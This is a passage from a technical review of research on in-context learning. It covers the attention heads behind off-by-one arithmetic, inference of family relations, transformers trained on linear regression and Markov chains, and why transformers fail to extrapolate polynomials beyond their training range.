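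The six heads also take part in other tasks. Ye and colleagues tested sums that are off by two, multiple-choice questions with every answer letter shifted forward by one, a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter forward by two, and addition in base 8. Disabling the six heads lowered accuracy on all four tasks, including to 12% on the multiple-choice questions and 36% on the cipher. Disabling the three weaker heads as well lowered accuracy on those two tasks to about zero.

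Base-8 addition shows the limits of this mechanism. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so a column carries when it reaches eight. For the two-digit problems in this test, the correct answer is the ordinary sum if the last digits add up to less than 8, and the ordinary sum plus 2 otherwise. The table gives an example of each case and Gemma-2's results on 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 demonstrations per prompt.

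| Problem | Ordinary sum | Base-8 sum | Last digits add up to | Correctly adjusted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 6 | 93 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 8 | 16 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 11 | 14 |

Gemma-2 usually gave the ordinary sum, whether or not the rule required changing it. It could add 2 on every problem when the demonstrations did so, but it mostly failed to learn when to add it. The model had to answer immediately, so this result is weak evidence about current reasoning models, which can work through the carrying in writing. A later section covers text adventures, which test rules with several interacting conditions.

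### Relations among unfamiliar names

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) used no demonstrations. Psychologists use the term "cognitive map" for an internal picture of how things are related, such as the one that lets a rat find a new route through a familiar maze. A typical prompt states that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, then asks whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The prompt never states that relation, so the model has to infer it.

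The tests covered 14 settings, including family trees, comparisons of age and height, genes that activate or repress one another, and equal variables. Qin and colleagues ran them on 11 models whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Accuracy rose markedly with size, and models above about 10 billion weights answered reliably in most settings. They did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the usual names. However, each problem had only three entities and two stated relations.

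To find out how the models represent a family, the researchers recorded activations on two prompts, one about Alice, Beth and Carol and the other about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". After the swap, the model treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter. If the activations at "Eve" had encoded the fact "has mother Daisy", the model should have treated Daisy as her mother. The result suggests that the model represents a person's place in the family separately from their name.

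The two parts appear to combine by simple addition:

activation(name, role) ≈ n(name) + r(role)

If so, subtracting the activation for Daisy as grandmother from the activation for Daisy as granddaughter should cancel her name and leave only the difference between the roles, r(granddaughter) − r(grandmother). Adding this difference to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Carol's should swap their roles, and in most settings the models answered as if it had. The exceptions all involved an ordering, such as north and south. The researchers suspect that later tokens in these settings keep a copy of the original roles.

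Another experiment tested when a model infers that Carol is Alice's granddaughter from a prompt saying that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter. The researchers wrote a second prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the model's activations from this prompt into the first one, from the start of the second relation through "Carol". If the model had already combined the two relations by that point, it should then have treated Carol as Alice's sister. It mostly still treated her as a granddaughter, so it seems to store the relations separately and combine them once the question arrives. Some family-tree questions gave the opposite result, and Qin and colleagues do not know why.

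They also found that looking up a person's role from her name uses different keys and values than looking up the name from the role. Changing Alice's keys and values for the second kind of lookup made Gemma 3 27B answer that Alice's daughter is Beth but that Beth's mother is Daisy, which is a contradiction. This is strong causal evidence that the model answers by looking up stored links, and shows that nothing forces those links to be consistent.

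### Recombination or new learning

Tong and colleagues' point about chaining familiar steps could explain all three sets of results, since pretraining gives models plenty of practice in noticing repeats, counting up by one and working out who someone's grandmother is.

This is clearly right for the family trees. The prompts state the relations in plain English and ask the model to draw valid inferences, so the model has new facts to work with but no rule to learn from examples. In off-by-one addition, the demonstrations have to supply the rule, but the model uses the same heads for sums, answer letters and ciphers, which suggests that it already had a "+1" operation to reuse. The cipher results also support this, because Gemma-2 did noticeably well only with shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. The training text probably contains plenty of 13-letter shifts, since people have long used them to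 hide spoilers and punchlines online. Without that exposure, it would be odd for 13 to be among the successful shifts if the model worked out each one from the demonstrations alone.

Even when a model only recombines operations it already knows, it needs the demonstrations to show which combination is meant, since 100 operations can form 10,000 ordered pairs. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) stresses that a model has to recognise that a task is composite and match its skills to the right steps. Off-by-one addition also counts as task learning by Pan and colleagues' test, because shuffling the answers among the sums would remove most of the evidence for "+1". The stronger claim that a model can build an operation it did not already have needs different evidence.

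A model can score well on an untrained rule without inferring it from the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues trained tiny transformers on an even mix of ordinary addition and off-by-two addition. The models scored 75.7% on off-by-one addition, which was absent from training, but only 16.0% and 10.6% on the two tasks they were trained on. They had apparently averaged the two rules, so that after seeing 1+1=2 and 1+1=4 in training, they tended to answer 3 whatever the demonstrations showed. A tester can detect this by changing the demonstrations and checking whether the answers change to match.

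Controlling which parts a model acquires in training would also help. When Şahin and colleagues removed the training signal for copying, they compared the result with a control model that had lost the signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the control still repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, against 13.3% for the first model, so the difference came from the choice of tokens rather than the amount of training. A similar experiment could remove the signal from every token that continues a count or an alphabet. If the resulting model could not learn off-by-one addition from demonstrations but its control could, then pretraining had supplied the "+1" part. If both could learn it, the first model must have built "+1" another way. The signal for counting would be hard to remove cleanly, because counting appears almost everywhere in text.

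Checking whether accuracy keeps rising with more demonstrations, the earlier test for task learning, can also help when the rule needs a part that the model lacks. The experimenter has to list the parts before the test, because almost any rule can be broken into familiar steps afterwards. Gao and Gao's models showed no such improvement on odd and even word lengths, which points to recombination. Base-8 addition is harder to classify. Gemma-2 can add 2 and can presumably tell whether two digits add up to at least 8, but it rarely combined these steps. It may have had all the parts but been unable to work out from the examples how to combine them.

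## Small transformers trained on linear functions

When researchers train a small transformer from scratch on problems generated by a formula, they know every rule it was trained on. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the setup that most of this research uses. Each rule is a list of coefficients, w, and each input, x, is a list of numbers of the same length. The output is the dot product w·x, which is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if w = (2, −1), the input (3, 1) gives 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that all follow the same w, then a new input whose output the network has to predict. The next prompt uses a different w.

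Garg and colleagues used 20 coefficients and drew them, like the inputs, from a bell curve. Their transformer had 9.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million different w's. They tested it on new w's, scaling the squared error so that a network that always answers 0 scores 1. The error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Twenty noise-free examples are normally enough to determine a linear function with 20 coefficients, so an ideal method would have had no error after 20.

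The network had not simply looked up a similar rule from its training, since even the best match among the 32 million training w's would have given an error of about 0.2. A second network trained on only 10,000 w's did about as well as the first, although its best match would have given an error of about 0.5.

The learned method has limits that a textbook formula would not. With 40 examples, tripling the size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58. Tripling the coefficients raised it only to 0.028, though the next section describes networks that fail when coefficients grow. The test bed also covers nonlinear functions. A transformer trained on small decision trees reached an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-learning program.

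### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Several known algorithms could produce such results, and researchers have compared trained networks with each of them.

| Algorithm | How it answers a new input |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Averages the outputs of the examples with the most similar inputs |
| Gradient descent | Starts from a guess for w and adjusts it in steps that reduce the squared error on the examples |
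| Least squares | Uses the w with the smallest squared error on the examples |
| Ridge regression | Does the same, but with a penalty on large coefficients, which helps when the outputs are noisy |
| Bayesian averaging | Averages the w's from training, giving more weight to those that fit the examples |

Garg and colleagues could rule out nearest neighbours as the model's method. They fixed the sign of each entry across all the example inputs, so the final input almost always lay in a different region from the examples, and the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004.

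Gradient descent attracted the most interest, because a single attention layer can carry out one step of it. For N examples, the loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step with step size η changes w to

w − (η/N) × Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If the starting guess is w = 0, the new w is (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ. Its prediction for a new input q is therefore

(η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·q)

This sum has the form of attention, in which a head adds up values in proportion to how well their keys match its search vector. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the operation that makes the attention weights add up to 1. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are their outputs and the search vector is q, linear attention computes this sum, and a final scaling supplies η/N. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit matrices that do this,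 provided that each position in the prompt holds both an input and its output.

Suppose the hidden rule is w = (2, −1), the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, and the new input is (2, 1). The correct answer is 3. With η = 1, the two calculations run as follows:

| | Gradient descent | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | New w = ½ × [2×(1, 0) − 1×(0, 1)] = (1, −0.5) | Matches with (2, 1): 2 for the first example, 1 for the second |
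| Second stage | (1, −0.5)·(2, 1) = 1.5 | ½ × [2×2 + 1×(−1)] = 1.5 |

Both give 1.5, halfway to the correct answer. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer also subtracts from each example's output the part that the new w predicts, which leaves 1 and −0.5. A second layer can repeat the calculation on these remainders and add 0.75, bringing the total to 2.25. A third brings it to 2.625. A step size of 2 would have reached 3 at once, but only because these two inputs are perpendicular and of length 1. When inputs overlap, no single step size works for every direction.

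Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single layer of linear attention to see whether it would learn the construction. Each problem had 10 coefficients and 10 examples. The trained weights matched the construction apart from a difference of scale. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged, and the trained layer and gradient descent deteriorated together on larger inputs. This is unusually direct evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent. It is also consistent with theory, since *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no single layer of this kind can outperform one step of gradient descent.

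The match with gradient descent is looser for networks that resemble real language models. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent and behaved more like a variant that also transforms the inputs, which partly corrects for the overlap between them. When inputs and outputs occupied separate positions, as words do in a text, two layers performed only one step of gradient descent, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each output next to its input. The researchers could train this version only by restoring the softmax in that layer. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the gradient-descent account depends on linear attention and on a special format that combines each input and its output in one token, while practical transformers use softmax.

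Algorithms other than gradient descent fit some networks better. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can implement either a gradient step or an update for ridge regression. They then trained a 16-layer network on noise-free problems with 8 coefficients. Its answers were much closer to those of least squares than to those of one gradient step, and the best-matching algorithm changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data. As Goddard and colleagues note, some researchers argue that transformers must instead use second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the loss and converge faster. Gao and Gao saw no sign of gradient descent in their language models. The gradient-descent account is therefore well supported for one simplified layer, but it is mostly an analogy for language models.

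Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, extended the test bed to written reasoning. They trained a layer of linear attention to estimate w in one go, then at test time fed each estimate back into the prompt and let the layer revise it. With m examples, each revision is

new w = old w − (1/m) × Γ⁻¹ × Σ xᵢ (xᵢ·old w − yᵢ)

where Γ is a matrix that records roughly how much the training inputs varied in each direction. This resembles Newton's method, a second-order method. It usually makes longer reasoning more accurate, but it can also do the reverse. If the test inputs have three times the variance of the training inputs in some direction, each revision multiplies the remaining error there by about 1 − 3 = −2. The estimate overshoots, and the error doubles with every step.

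### Context as a temporary change of weights

The derivation above treats the prompt as if it trained a tiny model inside the network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a more general version of this idea that also covers ordinary softmax attention. The feed-forward network that follows attention begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output at the final token when the prompt has no demonstrations, and a + δ the output when it has them. The same result follows from leaving a alone and changing W, because

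W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

With single numbers instead of matrices, suppose W = 3 and the demonstrations move a from 2 to 2.5, so the product is 7.5. Without the demonstrations, a stays at 2, and the network would produce the same result if W were 3.75. Dherin and colleagues confirmed in a 10-layer transformer that the two calculations agree to about one part in a million.

This follows from algebra, so it holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights. The actual weights stay fixed. ΔW depends on the final input as well as the demonstrations, so it is not a stored rule. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding demonstrations one at a time changes W in steps that have the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of changes can be written this way with a suitable loss for each step.

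Their experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned the same weights on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent and compared the result with the weight changes implied by the prompt. Test error fell in similar ways, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. They could also approximate the effect of a prompt with one fixed ΔW, fitted to as many as 100 different final inputs. The same ΔW also worked for inputs outside that set. At least on linear regression, the demonstrations affect the model much as a small amount of training would.

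### Memorised rules and general ones

The Bayesian account is more about the network's assumptions before it processes the prompt than about the steps of the calculation. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that a model behaves like the Bayesian recogniser in the first section, with a prior given by how heavily pretraining weighted each task it covered.

Linear functions make the account precise. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, distinguish a memorising predictor, whose prior contains only the rules that occurred in training, from a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution from which the experimenter drew those rules. The memorising predictor is the Bayesian averaging in the earlier table. It weights each training rule by

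exp(−(total squared error on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. When the coefficients come from a bell curve, the generalising predictor is ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

A case with one coefficient shows how differently they behave. Suppose training contained only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", the new rule is "multiply by 2.2", and σ² is 0.25. Every example in the prompt happens to be 1 → 2.2.

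| Number of examples | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.19 |

More examples only make the memorising predictor surer of the wrong rule, while the generalising predictor approaches 2.2.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two a transformer becomes by varying the number of different rules w in training. Each rule had 8 coefficients, and each prompt gave up to 16 examples with noisy outputs. With up to about 64 training rules, the network closely matched the memorising predictor, so it did well on those rules and badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew further, the network approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did.

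Most surprisingly, training longer on the same set of rules brought the network closer to ridge regression once the number of rules passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, even though the memorising predictor would have achieved a lower training loss. With up to roughly 16,000 rules, longer training encouraged memorisation, as one would expect. The threshold was lower for a smaller network. It only about doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

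Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training rules cannot fully explain in-context learning. They also tested a blurred version of the memorising predictor, to allow for a network that remembers each rule imprecisely, but the transformer still did better on new rules. This is strong evidence against a prior over the training rules, but a Bayesian account with a broader prior remains possible, since ridge regression is itself the ideal Bayesian predictor when coefficients are drawn from a bell curve.

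Wurgaft and colleagues offer such an account by applying Bayesian reasoning to the predictors themselves. In their theory, training gradually shifts a network's behaviour between the two predictors, according to how well each explains the data and how complex it is. A memorising predictor has to store every rule, so its complexity grows with the number of rules, while that of the general method stays the same. With three fitted constants, the theory closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training, on linear regression and two other kinds of problem. It also explains why networks trained on a moderate number of rules often generalise at first and then lose the ability as training continues: the better fit of memorisation eventually outweighs its complexity. A good score on new rules may therefore depend on when the experimenter stopped training.

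These comparisons concern outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind them, using sequences instead of linear functions. Each sequence moves among 10 states, and a rule, called a Markov chain, gives the probability of each next state from the current one. The researchers compared a two-layer transformer with four predictors:

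| Predictor | What it measures in the prompt | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | From those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | Which states follow which | From what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | By identifying a training chain and using its stored probabilities |
| 2-Mem | Which states follow which | By identifying a training chain, with better evidence, and using its stored probabilities |

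Every network began close to 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 training chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen, which can handle chains that never occurred in training. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the network would lose this ability with enough further training and memorise the training chains instead. Above that number, it apparently lacks the capacity to store the chains, so it continues to generalise.

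The two better predictors use different circuits. 2-Gen relies on an induction head. For 2-Mem, the network averages information about neighbouring states over the whole sequence into one vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from a sequence that followed another chain, the network's predictions followed that other chain. The vector plays the same role as the task vectors that Hendel and colleagues patched in language models. At least for Markov chains, then, task recognition and task learning use separate circuits, and a single network can move from one to the other during training.

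The lower threshold seems to come from a race between circuits. When the researchers slowed only the learning of the 2-Gen circuit, the number of chains needed for generalisation roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network a label identifying each chain, the number rose about tenfold. The network's eventual strategy therefore depends partly on which circuit becomes useful first, not only on which would work better in the end.

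### Rules from outside the training range

Raventós and colleagues drew the new rules from the same bell curve as the training rules, so the new rules lay within the range that training covered. Goddard and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a whole region of rules is missing from training.

They used 10 coefficients and gave every w a length of 1, so the possible rules form the surface of a sphere in 10 dimensions. They chose one point as the pole and trained each network only on w's in a cap around it. The cap's half-angle is the largest angle allowed between w and the pole, so 90° covers half the sphere and 180° covers all of it. They trained 12 networks, with half-angles from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, on prompts of 50 examples. They then tested each network on narrow bands of rules at different angles from the pole, up to 175°, which is nearly the opposite side.

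For caps below about 120°, the networks did well on new rules inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more still did somewhat better on the far side than the best Bayesian predictor for the cap. For caps of about 120° or more, the error was low and roughly the same at every angle, including in the part of the sphere absent from training. With noisy outputs, this change happened at about 135°.

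In 10 dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so these networks filled in a fairly small missing region. In three dimensions the same cap covers only 75%, yet Goddard and colleagues found the switch at about the same angle. The proportion of rules that a network was trained on therefore cannot set the threshold. Results were also similar for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

An ideal Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior could not have done this. Let v be the pole and φ the half-angle of the cap. Every w in the cap satisfies w·v ≥ cos φ. The Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of such w's, so it satisfies the same inequality whatever the examples are. A target rule at a larger angle δ from the pole has w·v = cos δ, which is less than cos φ. For φ = 120° and δ = 175°, the two cosines are −0.5 and −0.996. The estimate therefore misses by at least 0.496, and its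 expected squared error is at least about 0.25.

In practice it does worse. As examples accumulate, the weights concentrate on the rule in the cap that is closest to the target. That rule is 55° away, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for a predictor that always answers 0. More examples cannot correct this, because the prior gives the correct rule no weight.

The trained networks avoid this failure because they never become that ideal predictor. Above the switch, they perform much like least squares, which assumes nothing about where on the sphere w lies, though they are slightly less exact because least squares has no error after 10 noise-free examples. This may be partly because specialising to a wide cap helps little, since the examples will soon identify w whether or not the network knows that it is outside the missing 6% of the sphere. Prior knowledge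 helps more with a narrow cap, and networks trained on caps up to about 90° beat least squares when the prompt had only a few examples. The network trained on the 15° cap was worse than least squares when the prompt was long. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce the networks' behaviour outside the cap.

They also combined their measure of diversity with the one Raventós and colleagues used. They trained 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 cap sizes and 10 numbers of training rules (from 4 to 2,048). They counted a network as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error, and found three regimes.

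| Regime | New rules inside the cap | Rules near the opposite pole | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Fails | Fails | Few training rules |
| Specialised | Succeeds | Fails | Many training rules, narrow cap |
| General | Succeeds | Succeeds | Many training rules, wide cap |

The boundary of the general regime runs diagonally, so the number of rules a network needs in order to generalise depends on how widely they are spread. Training on many very similar rules still produces a specialised network. Such a network would pass any of the novelty tests described in the first section that used new rules from its training range. Only a test outside that range would distinguish it from a general one.

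A similar switch occurred at about 135° in a classification task. It also occurred when the hidden rule was a tiny neural network, at about 60° or 135° depending on how the researchers sampled the rules. The switch is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of linear regression, but it does not always occur at 120°.

The general solution still has a narrow scope. Every rule on the sphere is linear, so the networks met the form of the rule millions of times in training and only had to find its coefficients. This is task learning by Pan and colleagues' test, but the networks learned how to find the coefficients during training. The solution can also fail under other kinds of shift. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on coefficient vectors perpendicular to all those in training. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the perpendicular rules were too dissimilar,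 since the dot product, their measure of similarity, is zero. Another difference is that even a narrow cap includes some variation in every direction, whereas a network trained on vectors with no component in a certain direction gets no practice at estimating that component.

It is hard to say which regime a large language model is in. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Goddard and colleagues' measure is even harder to apply to language models, because it requires an angle between any two tasks, and the angle between translating a sentence and continuing a number sequence has no obvious definition.

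## Polynomials with coefficients outside the training range

Goddard and colleagues tested rules that pointed in new directions but were the same size as the training rules. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) changed the size instead in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained small transformers on polynomials whose coefficients lay between −1 and 1, then tested them on polynomials with larger coefficients. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply, even though the examples in each prompt determined the polynomial exactly.

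### Two definitions of in-context learning

A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so n + 1 noise-free examples with different inputs determine it. For a straight line, a + bx, two examples are enough. Naim and colleagues use this fact to define two kinds of success, each with a fixed tolerance for error:

- **In-distribution in-context learning.** The prediction is within the tolerance whenever the polynomial, the examples and the new input all come from the training distributions and the prompt has at least n + 1 examples.
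- **Distribution-independent in-context learning.** The prediction is within the tolerance for every polynomial of that degree, every new input, and every set of examples that determines the polynomial.

The second definition requires the examples to identify the function, so ambiguous examples cannot explain a failure. In theory, least squares satisfies this definition for linear functions. Taken literally, though, the definition is so strict that even ordinary computer arithmetic would fail it for large enough numbers, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. It is more informative to measure how far from the training range a method still works.

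### The rise in error

Naim and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each degree from 1 to 6. They drew inputs and coefficients uniformly from −1 to 1, and each prompt contained up to 40 examples. At test time they kept the inputs in that range but drew the coefficients from wider ranges. The table gives the results for degree 1. The scaled error, as before, is 1 for a network that always answers 0. Kernel ridge regression is a standard curve-fitting method based on similarities between inputs.

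| Largest test coefficient | Transformer, squared error | Transformer, scaled error | Kernel ridge regression, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 0.0007 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 0.52 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 | 0.0023 |

Least squares stayed exact throughout. Outputs ten times as large make the squared error a hundred times as large even if a method's relative accuracy is unchanged, and this accounts for the whole increase in the kernel method's error. The transformer's error grew by a factor of about three million.

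Naim and colleagues call this a cliff-shaped collapse, which describes the first part of the curve better than the rest. The network was still fairly accurate at twice the training range and clearly failing at three times, but the scaled error rose more gradually after that. Polynomials of the other degrees gave much the same curve, with squared errors of 0.3 to 0.5 at three times the range and 29 to 38 at ten times.

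A network trained on inputs from 0 to 1 also failed on inputs from −1 to 0, so large numbers are not the only cause of failure. The problem also appeared with 10-dimensional inputs and rules given by small random neural networks. In that setting, the scaled error rose from 0.23 to 0.79 when the outputs were ten times as large, and to 0.77 when the input range was three times as wide.

### Why the output has a ceiling

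The first proposed cause is the normalisation step that standard transformers apply just before they produce an output. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry:

normalised z = γ × (z − mean) / √(variance + c) + β

The constant c is tiny and prevents division by zero. Naim and colleagues prove that if a network computes its prediction as a continuous function of this normalised vector, the size of the prediction can never exceed a fixed number B, whatever the prompt.

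The proof is short. Before γ and β come in, a vector with d entries has a squared length of d × variance / (variance + c), which is at most d. Its length is therefore at most √d. Scaling and shifting can raise this to no more than

(largest |γ|) × √d + |β|

Every vector that reaches the output stage thus lies inside one fixed closed ball. A continuous function on a closed ball is bounded, so the network's output is bounded too. Since every non-constant polynomial is unbounded, such a network cannot achieve distribution-independent in-context learning over all inputs.

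Only the final normalisation has this effect. Transformers also normalise inside each layer, but each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a large value can bypass the internal normalisation and still be large when it reaches the final one.

The theorem is correct, but it explains only part of the collapse because it does not specify how large B is. When Naim and colleagues retrained the network without the final normalisation, its squared error at three times the training range was 0.63, almost the same as before. They also found that predictions settle at fixed values as the new input moves far outside the training range. In one straight-line network, with a more elaborate input and output stage, these values were about −0.39 and 0.15. Outputs in training ran from −2 to 2, so the network could produce larger numbers than these.

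Another test multiplied every output in the prompt by the same factor. If the examples 0 → 0.2 and 1 → 0.5 lead a method to predict 0.8 for an input of 2, then 0 → 2 and 1 → 5 should lead it to predict 8. Least squares passes this test. The transformers' predictions grew much more slowly than the example outputs, with or without final normalisation. The transformers had therefore not learned a correct regression method, even when the ceiling that normalisation puts on their outputs was removed.

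### Attention on too few positions

The second proposed cause is that attention concentrates on a small part of the prompt. Softmax turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating them, so moderate gaps between scores become large gaps between weights. If the highest of n scores exceeds all the others by at least Δ, its position receives at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−Δ))

of the attention. A prompt with 40 examples and a new input has 81 positions. A gap of 3 guarantees the top position 20% of the attention, and a gap of 6 guarantees it 83%.

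Naim and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was using 1 / Σa², where the a's are the attention weights. This equals n when attention is spread evenly over n positions and 1 when a single position gets all of it. In the first layer of the degree-1 network, the average fell to about 1.8 when they drew the new input from a range nine times as wide as in training.

They also analyse a simplified case, a single attention layer with no normalisation and no information about word order. Each head scores a position by multiplying the new input, the number at that position and a constant α fixed in training. Suppose the new input is 10 and the prompt contains 0.5, −0.8 and 1. With α = 1, the scores for those three numbers are 5, −8 and 10, but the new input's score for itself is 100, so the head attends almost entirely to the new input. With α = −1, the four scores become −5, 8, −10 and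 −100, and the head attends to −0.8 only because it is the smallest number.

As the new input x grows, the layer's output therefore approaches x times a fixed vector, plus a remainder that stops growing. The examples affect only the remainder. The correct answer for a straight line grows as b × x, and the model can learn the slope b only from the examples. This explains how one layer goes wrong, but a 12-layer network with normalisation could behave differently.

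The attention measurements also don't cover the setting of the main result. They come from moving the new input outside its range, while the errors in the table come from enlarging the coefficients and leaving the inputs unchanged. Attention may well concentrate in the second case too.

### Attempted repairs

If either mechanism were the main cause, removing it should reduce the error. The next table shows the squared error on straight lines for several modified networks, each trained from scratch.

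| Network | Largest coefficient 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.1 |
| No final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 36.0 |
| Softmax adjusted to spread attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.4 |
| Linear attention, without softmax | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.7 |
| No attention and no normalisation | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 41.9 |
| Inputs and coefficients up to 10 in training | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
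| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

The network without attention or normalisation processes each example separately, averages the results and predicts from the average. It has neither of the proposed bottlenecks, yet it did worse than the standard transformer. Naim and colleagues conclude that removing the bottlenecks is not enough for success, but the result also shows that a network can fail without either of them. Much of the collapse may have a simpler explanation. Training rewarded these networks only for being right within a certain range, and many functions that are right within that range are wrong outside it. If so, the bottlenecks would account for the particular way a transformer fails, but not for why it fails at all.

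Several changes to the training did little to improve performance outside the training range. With longer training, the error within the range levelled off at a low value, and Naim and colleagues think still more training is unlikely to help outside it. Teaching the constant and the slope separately made the network worse even on coefficients within the range, where the error was 0.11. Changing the order in which a network was trained on different degrees changed the errors but did not prevent the collapse outside the range. However, some of these networks forgot earlier degrees as they learned later ones, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

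Rescaling each prompt by the size of its own outputs helped far outside the training range, but it raised the error within the range from 0.000009 to 0.10. Unfamiliar output sizes are therefore only part of the problem.

Widening the training range helped up to a point. A network trained on values up to 5 had a squared error of 0.03 on coefficients up to 5, but 1.61 on coefficients up to 10. Both this network and the one trained on values up to 10 were much less precise on small coefficients than the original network. Training on values up to 100 failed, with errors above 2,000. Azizian and Hasan (2025) describe a related trade-off in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* In their theory, training distributions that include more extreme cases make it easier to pick out the right task after a shift but harm generalisation, especially when data is scarce.

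The one design that held up combines a transformer with standard ridge regression. The transformer receives only the inputs and turns each one into 16 features, and the regression then fits the outputs to those features. Because the outputs enter only through the regression formula, multiplying them by ten multiplies the prediction by ten. The squared error grew about a hundredfold between the first and last columns, so the relative error barely changed.

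### New directions and larger scales

These failures may not conflict with the results of Goddard and colleagues, whose networks, once trained on a wide enough cap, handled coefficient vectors nearly opposite its centre. Those vectors differed only in direction. They all had length 1, and the inputs came from a bell curve that looks the same in every direction, so the outputs had the same spread for every rule and the networks never had to produce unusually large numbers.

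The new directions were also more similar to the training data than they sound. In a 120° training cap, the coefficient along the pole runs from 1 down to −0.5, and a test rule 175° from the pole has a coefficient of about −1. Training on that cap therefore includes positive coefficients of that size and smaller negative ones. Training on a cap of 90° or less includes no negative coefficients in that direction, and networks trained that way failed on the far side. This fits with the failure on inputs from −1 to 0 after training only on inputs from 0 to 1. In one experiment, Goddard and colleagues also restricted the inputs instead of the rules, and saw a similar though noisier switch to general success at about 105°.

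Goddard and colleagues also tested changes of scale. Networks trained on caps of about 45° or more succeeded on coefficient vectors shorter than 1, which produce smaller outputs, but the paper reports no such success for longer vectors. Naim and colleagues tested only larger coefficients, so the two papers are compatible. Together they suggest that a network can apply a learned method to smaller numbers and new combinations of familiar ones more easily than to larger numbers.

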